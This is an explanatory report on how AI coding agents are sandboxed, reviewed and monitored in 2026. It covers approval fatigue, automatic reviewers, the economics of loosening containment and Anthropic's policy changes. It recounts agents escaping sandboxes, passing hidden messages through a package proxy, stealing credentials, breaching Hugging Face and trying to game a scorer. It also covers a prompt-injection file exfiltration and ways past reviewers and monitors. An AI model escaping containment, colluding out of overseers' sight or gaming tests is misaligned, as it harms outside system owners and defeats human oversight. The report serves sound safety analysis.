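Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on its allowlist, and Anthropic had assumed that traffic to a trusted address was safe. An outside researcher showed that a file with hidden instructions could make Claude upload the user's documents to somebody else's Anthropic account. The sandbox worked as designed, because the upload went to an allowed address. A proxy now rejects requests to Anthropic that don't carry the session token of the virtual machine Cowork is running in.

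Isolation also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. Across the three products, Anthropic found that standard components such as virtual machines had been reliable, but its own additions had failed.

### The Codex sandbox

OpenAI designed Codex to run in the programmer's existing environment, because a working laptop usually has many tools and settings that are tedious to reproduce in a container. The operating system restricts each command that Codex runs. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026, explains the defaults and what can still go wrong under each.

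Codex can write inside the workspace, so it doesn't have to ask before every edit. A few folders there remain read-only, including the one with Codex's settings, because an agent that could edit its settings might loosen its own limits. The remaining risk comes from other programs that use files in the workspace. For example, some projects contain a code formatter that the programmer's editor runs on every save. If the agent altered the formatter, the editor would run its version outside the sandbox.

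Codex can also read most files that the user can. Restricting it to files in the project would break many programming tools, which depend on files all over the machine. But with this access, Codex may be able to read access keys stored outside the project.

The network is off by default, so a command cannot upload what it has read. The agent also cannot download libraries, so many tasks need an exception. Giving the agent broad read access is fairly safe while nothing can leave the machine, but a user who turns on the network to fetch one library also removes the main protection for every key the agent can read. Cowork, by contrast, shows Claude very few files but needs a network connection, and the leak happened through that connection.

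A default also has to be enforceable. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (Wiesen), an OpenAI engineer recounts that Windows users originally had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. His first sandbox directed programs to send their traffic to a dead address, which would have worked for many of them. But a malicious program, or a harmless one with its own networking code, could ignore the instruction. The final version, which an administrator must set up, runs commands under separate user accounts whose traffic the Windows firewall can block.

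Claude Code and Codex both let an approved command run outside the sandbox, so a careless approval can remove that command's isolation. In November 2026 the software developer Simon Willison published prototypes of a stricter arrangement he calls external sandboxes (Willison, 2026, *External sandboxes for coding agents*). They run every command from Claude Code, Codex or another agent called Pi in a separate Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and network hosts the user has listed.

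### What the 93% figure means

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. If users approved harmful requests at the same rate, they would stop about 7% of them.

The figure alone does not show that this happens, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose two users each review the same 1,000 requests from an agent, 10 of which are harmful. The careful user refuses all 10, plus 60 that are harmless but unnecessary. The careless user refuses 70 at random, which on average stops fewer than one harmful request. Both approve 93%. Telling them apart requires showing users requests already known to be harmful and counting how many they refuse.

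Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers working on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, a rate roughly twice the simple estimate from the 93% figure but still very poor.

The refusal rate also fell with repetition, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is better evidence of approval fatigue than any overall approval rate. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than programmers whose own files were at stake. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful.

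According to Anthropic, users were approving 97% of permission prompts in normal use by August 2026. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure caution, but it does suggest that users are willing to refuse an agent when they have something worth reading.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show only one line with a raw command. A command that starts a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traced 105 of 290 reports partly to failures of user review. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not conveyed what the command would do.

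Clearer prompts may help a good deal. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Yan's figures imply that the people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, against 54% for the automatic reviewer and 40% for the standing rules. The rules did badly because people mostly set them to "ask" and then approved the actions when asked.

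That 60% is far higher than the rate for Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, with a description of each, while a programmer may see hundreds of raw commands. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show what caused the gap, but together they suggest that people are not simply bad at supervising agents.

Outside Anthropic, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar decline in attention when people reviewed finished code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% became more lenient and 35% stricter, and reviewers put less effort into comments over time. Some reviewers could have become more lenient because the agents had earned their trust. In Anthropic's data, experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupted the agent more often, so they had partly replaced approving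 each action with interrupting the agent as it worked.

Users who tire of approval prompts can turn them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Limits loosen gradually this way, because a rule written to get through one tedious job stays in force for every later one.

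### From approval prompts to automatic review

A sandbox removes prompts for actions that stay inside it. In 2026 developers also began to use models to decide on the actions that would leave it. OpenAI calls its version Auto-review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 Codex actions inside the company:

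- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.
- 720 needed to leave it, and the reviewing agent approved 713 of them.
- The reviewer refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

Without the reviewer, all 720 would have interrupted somebody.

On a separate sample of real requests, the reviewer approved 99.1%, more than Claude Code's users did. In tests with invented dangerous requests, it refused 90.3% when the agent had gone too far on its own and 99.3% when the request came from planted instructions. A reviewer can therefore approve nearly everything in ordinary work and still catch most harmful requests.

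Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, uses a two-stage classifier. A quick first check leans towards blocking, and a slower check with more reasoning reviews whatever the first one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It doesn't receive tool output either, so most planted instructions don't reach it.

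Anthropic first reported that the full process blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of real cases in which Claude had overstepped. There were only 52 of those cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The process also missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, asking the agent to tidy up a proposed change does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

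In the August study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had blocked. Anthropic also hired the firm Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts to hijack Claude through planted instructions. None succeeded against the three newest models in auto mode. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review, but OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer before Anthropic published the result.

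All of these figures come from companies measuring their own products or from contractors they paid. The August study also used obviously dangerous commands, while the earlier 17% came from less clear-cut cases that arise in real work. Automatic review can still be justified if the classifier does better than the people it replaces, even if its error rate is high in some settings. It very probably does better than somebody approving the hundredth prompt of the day. Anthropic conceded that the change is arguably worse for a user who reads every request carefully.

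A classifier has weaknesses that a tired human reviewer does not. An agent usually looks for another route after a refusal, so the classifier has to be right several times. If it misses 10% of harmful requests and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 27%. Real attempts aren't independent, but the added risk from repeated attempts is a good reason to cap them. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex stops after repeated refusals. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review isn't guaranteed to stop a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

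Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional preview, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* still advised people to use it in isolated environments. In August 2026 it became the default on several plans. By mid-November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has also adopted automatic review. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, explains that Cursor did so because people stop reading approval prompts carefully after enough repetition.

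### One bug fix under four settings

To compare the settings, suppose a programmer asks the bug-fixing agent to correct the dates on a company's invoices. The agent needs to edit a file, run the tests and download a library, but it also tries several things nobody asked for. The settings below combine features of Claude Code and Codex, and the exact behaviour varies between products.

| What the agent tries | Approval for each action | Sandbox, with prompts at its edge | Sandbox, with automatic review at its edge | Full access |
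|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice code | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit the faulty file | Asks the user | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Run the tests | Asks the user | Runs inside the sandbox | Runs inside the sandbox | Runs with all the user's access |
| Download a missing library | Asks the user | Asks the user | Reviewer decides, and will usually approve | Runs |
| Post the invoice code on a public site to share it | Asks the user | Asks the user | Reviewer should refuse | Runs |
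| Delete an old folder outside the project | Asks the user | Asks the user | Reviewer should refuse unless the user requested it | Runs |
| Alter a formatter in the project that the editor will run later | Asks the user | Runs | Runs | Runs |

Requiring approval for each action may be less safe than it looks. The user can refuse anything that changes a file or leaves the machine, but may have stopped reading the prompts by the time a request to post the code publicly arrives after 40 routine edits and test runs. A sandbox lets those edits and tests run without approval, so the same request may be only the second prompt of the afternoon, and the user is more likely to read it.

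Automatic review lets the programmer leave Claude working unattended. The public posting is a realistic test of that review, because a similar case occurred inside Anthropic. Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, and auto mode blocked the attempt. Going by the figures above, though, the reviewer will sometimes approve such a request while nobody is watching.

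Neither sandboxed setting stops the agent from altering the formatter, because the file is inside the workspace, where the agent can make changes without asking anyone. To keep an altered formatter from running, the programmer would have to make the formatter's folder read-only or prevent the editor from running programs that the agent can change.

Full access is the worst choice on a laptop with company passwords, because only the model's training prevents a mistake from affecting anything the user can reach. The same setting is reasonable in a disposable virtual machine that holds a copy of the project, has no credentials and can contact only a few chosen addresses. Anthropic provides a container configuration for running Claude unattended without approval prompts.

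### How the range of tools grew

Permissions became more complicated as developers gave models more to do. Each of ChatGPT's 2023 plugins had a short list of functions, so a developer could tell fairly well from the list what the model might do.

In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, a test feature that let Claude look at a screen, move the cursor, click and type. Claude could now operate almost any program that a person could, without a special connection, so its possible actions could not all be listed. Anthropic had trained the model for this skill on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and for safety had given it no internet access during that training.

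Anthropic argued that it was better to release computer use early, while the model was still too weak to pose severe risks, so that the company could find and fix safety problems before a much more capable model had the same tools. This is a good argument for a limited trial but a weaker one for general release, because customers build their work around a feature, and the developer may then find it hard to withdraw if a later model needs tighter limits.

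Browser agents such as OpenAI's Operator followed in 2025. In July OpenAI combined browsing with a command line and access to users' accounts in ChatGPT agent. In August Anthropic began testing Claude in the Chrome browser with 1,000 users. In its own tests, planted instructions had succeeded 23.6% of the time without new defences and 11.2% of the time with them. An agent in somebody's browser may already be logged in to their email and bank, so Anthropic kept the trial small and blocked some kinds of site, including financial services.

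Help Net Security's *Codex can now operate between apps. Where are the boundaries?* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Codex combined these tools in one product. It could operate any application on a Mac and had a built-in browser and more than 90 plugins. It could also remember earlier work and schedule tasks for itself over days or weeks, so an approval might affect what the agent did a week later, when the user had forgotten about it. Requests to control an application still go to the user and not to the automatic reviewer, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

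Developers gave agents even more access inside their own companies. In its May 2026 account, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access had since become routine, and Anthropic said its developers were more productive as a result.

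## Why developers loosen containment

In May 2026, Anthropic defended giving agents access that it would have rejected a year earlier, weighing how likely a failure was and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards had steadily made failures less likely, but the possible damage kept growing as models gained abilities and access. Agents were also taking on tasks that had once needed a person or even a team, so restricting them meant giving up more and more useful work. Anthropic concluded that the balance now strongly favours using them, as long as developers can make the products safe.

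Anthropic was arguing for giving agents more work inside firm limits, and it left its engineers to cap the blast radius, meaning the damage a failure could do. In April 2026 it held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the blast radius too large. It expects wider release of models with similar abilities to become appropriate as defenders strengthen critical systems, which would reduce the potential damage.

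### How the calculation can go wrong

The expected loss from an agent is the number of runs, times the chance of failure per run, times the damage per failure. Making failures ten times rarer doesn't reduce the expected loss if either the damage per failure or the number of runs grows tenfold. Both increases are likely, because people give a reliable agent more access and more work.

The chance of failure is also hard to express as one number, because it depends on how persistent the attacker is. In a test of planted instructions that Anthropic cites, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

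Anthropic found that weaker models misread situations and make obvious errors, while more capable ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions. Its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and have recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. A developer that counts only ordinary mistakes could therefore see its failure rate fall while the failures that containment is meant to stop become more common.

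### An invented example

Suppose a developer runs an agent 100,000 times a month with an open network. In one run in every 10,000, the agent exceeds its permitted bounds and causes $200,000 of damage, so the expected loss is $2m a month. Isolating the agent would prevent $1.9m of that loss and cost $1.2m in staff time, equipment and delays, a net saving of $0.7m a month.

But if the developer bears only 30% of the harm, and the owners of the websites and servers that the agent disrupts bear the rest, isolation saves the developer just $0.57m. A developer that considers only its own finances would then open the network. The table shows how the result changes with the failure rate and the damage, assuming that isolation always costs the same and prevents 95% of the harm.

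| Case | Monthly loss with an open network | Harm prevented by isolation | Net benefit of isolation to everyone | Developer's 30% of the harm prevented | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $2m | $1.9m | $0.7m | $0.57m | Open |
| Failures ten times rarer | $0.2m | $0.19m | −$1.01m | $0.057m | Open |
| Failures ten times rarer, each ten times as damaging | $2m | $1.9m | $0.7m | $0.57m | Open |
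| Original failure rate, each ten times as damaging | $20m | $19m | $17.8m | $5.7m | Isolate |

When failures become ten times rarer, opening the network is right for everyone, because isolation then costs more than it saves. Anthropic's argument, when it works, describes this situation. If the damage per failure then grows tenfold, isolation is worth its cost again, but the developer still has no financial reason to pay for it, because it would have to bear at least 63% of the harm ($1.2m out of $1.9m) for isolation to pay for itself. If the damage grows and the failure rate does not fall, even a 30% share is enough, so a developer that considered only its finances would still guard against harms that are both large and frequent.

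Rare failures are also harder to learn from. If failures average one a month, about 37% of months would pass without any, whereas a month without failures would be almost impossible at an average of ten. The expected loss may be just as large at the lower rate, but a manager who sees two or three quiet months might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the limits are stricter than necessary.

### Reasons that developers have given

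Making agents useful is the reason developers give most openly for loosening containment, and they used it to justify looser limits on Codex, Cowork and Claude's access inside Anthropic.

The delays that containment causes researchers became much better documented in the summer of 2026, when companies tightened their limits and reported the effects. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the other work one job at a time. By 18 August, many jobs involving Astra, a then-unreleased model, were still waiting.

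Closer monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being watched. Before the break-in, OpenAI had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run that used tools. It did not give computing power as the reason, but needing that much is an obvious reason to monitor less.

Anthropic also had to divert resources from product work after its own incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

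These figures probably overstate what containment costs a company that plans for it from the start, because rebuilding a system in a hurry is expensive. They still explain why a researcher with a deadline might ask for an exception and a manager might grant it.

Convenience may also explain why OpenAI's agents could contact the package proxy through which they later reached the internet. Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack, a technology news site, that this access was unnecessary because the agents could have asked a person or an agent outside the sandbox to put the packages in a read-only location. Somebody would have had to build and staff that arrangement, which would have slowed experiments. This explanation is an inference, because OpenAI did not answer The Stack's questions about its sandboxing.

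Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's engineers did not simply put speed first. In a public talk on 1 July 2026, Abhishek Bhardwaj, a member of the company's technical staff, said that running an agent's commands directly on the host machine gives the best performance but exposes the host's operating system. He recommended small virtual machines instead and said that secure sandboxes had to take priority over performance. According to OpenAI, the sandbox design was sound and the flaw was in the proxy.

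Testers also remove safeguards to get valid results. If a model refuses to attack a practice server, its low score is little evidence of what it could do for a criminal who had found a way around the refusals. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* says the models involved ran with reduced refusals of cyber tasks "for evaluation purposes". Anthropic's incidents also involved models without their normal cyber safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in one test, Axios reports.

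This is a good reason to switch off refusals in a test, but not by itself a reason to connect the test to the internet. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests needs stronger containment, because containment is now the main protection. Some testers argue that a cyber test needs live systems to be realistic, but others disagree.

Developers also want realism in training. An agent that has practised only on tidy simulations may do badly on real websites, which change, break and contain misleading text. The live web also supplies current information, which is why WebGPT's researchers used it. It is much less clear how much realism a modern agent would lose if it used a large stored copy of the web instead.

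### Reasons that outsiders infer

Revenue is an obvious motive, since an agent that can do more is easier to sell, but the published accounts don't show a developer opening a network specifically to earn more. Anthropic has come closest to acknowledging the tension, though only in general terms. It wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, that safety work sometimes requires sacrifices and can conflict with immediate competitive and commercial priorities.

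The evidence that competition leads developers to loosen containment is somewhat stronger. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* summarises a Financial Times report based on more than half a dozen people who knew about the matter. They said the break-in came as OpenAI was using increasingly aggressive training methods in a race with Anthropic to develop the best cyber abilities. Some said OpenAI had been warned that a model might break out and hack, because models in earlier tests had escaped their environments and attempted real damage. The sources are unnamed, and aggressive training is not the same as weak isolation. Still, if the warnings were as described, OpenAI had a reason to tighten its isolation before it trained models that were better at hacking.

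Developers may take risks because the harm falls on other people. No developer says this, so it is an inference from who is harmed, and it doesn't require bad intentions. A developer sees the expense of isolation and the delays to its experiments every week, but it may never see the hours that another company's staff spend investigating strange traffic. By OpenAI's own account, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and OpenAI only later established that its models were responsible.

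An externality is harm to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Customers can read a contract, set permissions and switch to another company, but the owner of a server that an agent probes has not agreed to anything and may not know which company to complain to.

Developers bear some of the harm themselves. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud infrastructure. The 30% in the example is invented, and the share developers bear surely varies from one failure to another. It will tend to be high when an agent damages the developer's own systems and low when it does small amounts of harm to many strangers, who have little reason to sue.

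### Competition between two developers

Making developers pay for more of the harm would help, but competition can undo the effect. Suppose the law makes two developers, A and B, each pay for 80% of the harm their agents cause. With the original figures, isolation saves each developer $1.52m and costs $1.2m, so either would isolate if it had no rival. Now suppose a developer with an open network produces better agents and takes $1m of business a month from a rival that isolates. If both open their networks, neither takes business from the other.

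Compared with a world where both isolate, their monthly gains and losses are:

| | B isolates | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **A isolates** | A: $0; B: $0 | A: −$1m; B: +$0.68m |
| **A opens** | A: +$0.68m; B: −$1m | A: −$0.32m; B: −$0.32m |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by opening its network, whatever the other does, so both open, and each ends up $0.32m worse off than if both had isolated. Outsiders lose another $0.38m for each developer that opens.

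An agreement could solve the problem if each developer could check that the other was keeping to it. Checking is difficult because research networks are private, and competition law may also restrict what rivals can agree on. In its post about its incidents, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

The result also depends on A and B having similar interests. If B bore only 30% of the harm, it would gain $0.63m a month when both opened their networks, so it would not want an agreement to isolate. A could set an example by isolating for years without changing B's choice. Outsiders who wanted B to isolate would need a law or much greater liability for B.

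Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, thinks the real industry is more like this second case. In Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, he rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the present situation. He argues that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He doesn't name these companies, so readers can't check the claim.

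The competitive argument is much stronger for a pause in development than for ordinary containment. A company could lose its place in the industry during a long pause, while using a stored copy of the web or a stricter proxy might delay it by a few weeks. In the example, the dilemma disappears if an open network wins less than $0.32m of business from the rival. A developer that cites competition as a reason to leave a network open should therefore be able to say roughly how much it would lose by closing it.

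### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic originally dealt with this problem by making a promise that did not seem to depend on what rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the promise as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready. The promise covered much more than containment, including protection against misuse and theft of the model weights.

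Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still commits to delaying highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

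Neither commitment applies if even one capable competitor is careless and close behind, which is also when competition puts the most pressure on a developer to continue. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic has since clarified that it may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. The policy therefore permits a pause in that situation but does not require one.

Anthropic's main reason was that overall risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, did not think unilateral commitments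 made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- The thresholds for stricter safeguards had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and the political mood favoured growth and competitiveness.
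- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had called its top level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Karnofsky adds that the old rule distorted the company's assessment of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that no model had. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Containment can have the same problem. If every serious alert stops an expensive training run, the people who classify alerts have a reason to rate them as less serious.

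Critics replied that Anthropic had presented the promise as firmer than it was. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, and argued that a promise to pause is not a commitment if the company can change it at any time. Another complained that few people had mentioned how much money Anthropic's leaders stood to gain from a stock market listing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

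The old policy did have an escape clause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, the 2023 version allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency. A later version also allowed them if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself more tightly.

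Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but became more positive. They preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it probably would not keep, and they noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard. But they thought an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a published report admitting high risk would not provoke the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

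This relaxation was deliberate, since Anthropic announced it, explained it and put it through its approval process. The collective-action argument is a good reason not to promise a pause that could last years, but a poor reason to avoid less demanding promises. Williams and Freund suggest some that Anthropic could have made on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it deploys very capable models.

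Anthropic's later conduct also complicates the claim that a company can't slow down by itself. After its 2026 incidents, it paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it improved monitoring and hardened its sandboxes. OpenAI had paused some of its training that summer, so Anthropic was not falling behind a rival training at full speed, but neither company waited for a binding agreement before pausing.

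### What pushes developers to keep the limits

Liability should make a developer take more of the harm to outsiders into account. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) suggests that a company could be responsible for damage by rogue agents it created, depending partly on its internal controls. But that liability is uncertain, and a legal risk that nobody can estimate is easy to leave out of a budget. Fortune also describes regulators as slow to develop oversight.

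Reputation affects a company even without a court case. In his July talk, two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, Bhardwaj warned that a company that loses trust once finds it very hard to regain. But reputation only discourages failures that the public is likely to hear about and trace to the right company.

Business customers press developers both to loosen containment and to tighten it. They want agents that can reach their files and accounts, but their security teams ask how to secure the connections and why their monitoring software can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine. A developer that couldn't answer might lose the sale. These questions are mostly about the customer's own data, though, and customers have little reason to ask how the developer isolates a model during training.

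Staff can object before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's policy lets them report possible violations anonymously and requires the company to protect them from retaliation. They can also leave. One critic of the new policy said people had made career decisions based on the old promise, and Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples.

Written safety policies can also slow a company down. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. The framework therefore required the company to slow development until suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The slowdown came after the Hugging Face incident, so it is hard to tell how much of it was due to the rule and how much to embarrassment over the incident.

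### The case for early exposure

The best argument for loosening containment is that perfect isolation can keep developers from finding a system's weaknesses. A sealed test has no customers clicking through tedious prompts or strangers sending files with hidden instructions. A developer that waits until a model is very capable before exposing it to these conditions may discover all the problems at once, when mistakes do the most harm. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it released computer use in 2024.

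Anthropic's later experience provides some support for this. Approval fatigue appeared once people were using Claude Code, and outsiders reported both the flaw in Claude Code's folder-trust check and the leak from Cowork. Anthropic's engineers might have found these problems on their own, but they had designed the products without noticing them.

Yet some lessons did not require public exposure. Anthropic counts the internal exercise in which Claude sent out cloud credentials among the incidents that taught it the most, along with the Cowork leak. A developer that wants to justify exposure should therefore explain why it could not learn the same thing from a staged attack, a fake service or a stored website.

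The exposure also has to be small enough that what developers learn justifies the harm. A small trial with willing users, like Anthropic's first test of Claude in Chrome, can meet that standard. Letting a training run contact any server on the internet is much harder to defend, because the people it might harm haven't volunteered and the developer can't undo what happens on their machines.

Even a useful lesson from a trial of an agent can go out of date. When the results of Anthropic's biological studies came in, more powerful models were already available. Somebody also has to act on the results. If the Financial Times' sources are right, OpenAI had already seen models escape test environments before the Hugging Face break-in but did not respond sufficiently.

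## How models reached real systems in 2026

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in lists several warnings from the two months before the break-in, in addition to those the Financial Times' sources described. Staff investigated the agents in response to one of these warnings, then let them continue.

The break-in was the most serious of several cases in 2026 in which models being tested reached computers whose owners weren't involved in the test. OpenAI trusted a service its agents were allowed to use, but the service gave them a way onto the internet. Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, wrongly believed that all its test environments were sealed. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected its agents to the internet and expected them to attack only the practice networks.

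### The package proxy at OpenAI

The agents' only route to the outside was a package proxy, which OpenAI trusted to do nothing except supply packages. Many agents shared one credential for the proxy, so agents working on separate tasks could all leave files there.

On 8 May, a training task referred an agent to online documents it couldn't open. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to get online through the proxy, but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the proxy asking for a missing data file it needed. Agents on other tasks found notes like this and added their own, and the proxy became their message board.

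Staff then had several chances to step in:

- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the proxy. At about the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of disallowed internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. They saw that agents were using the proxy to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
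- Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents put the proxy out of action. Responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credential and blocked the weaknesses they had found.
- On 7 July, cyber evaluations resumed. A few minutes after midnight (UTC), agents were on the internet again.
- On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity by the proxy's accounts led staff to start shutting the evaluation down, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's own stores.

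The June responders understood fairly well what the agents were doing. But according to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The repair also closed the known flaws without changing the original assumption. The rebuilt proxy could still go online, so one more flaw was enough to let agents reach the internet through it.

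Once online, the agents found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and combined them with weaknesses in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production machines, copied private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also misused accounts at two other services.

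Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its data was affected. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service.

### Why the agents kept going

Two models took part. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. Both ran without the cyber safeguards that customers' versions have.

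Many of the tasks may have had no solution. In OpenAI's tests, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the people who built the test say that some may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them work longer. An agent that cannot finish a task and has plenty of time left will try less and less sensible things, so impossible tasks are a hazard as well as a scoring problem.

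OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a slightly different account after examining the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test's scorer worked, and less at stealing answer keys.

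Keeping answers off the internet would remove the reason to steal them, but it would do little to stop an agent that is trying to learn how the scorer works. METR also found that more than half of the agents on the message board took part, which makes it hard to blame a single unusual run.

### What OpenAI thinks would have stopped it

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the text it writes to work through a problem before acting, and flags signs of misconduct. But the company had used it mainly on internal coding agents, not on research runs like these. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

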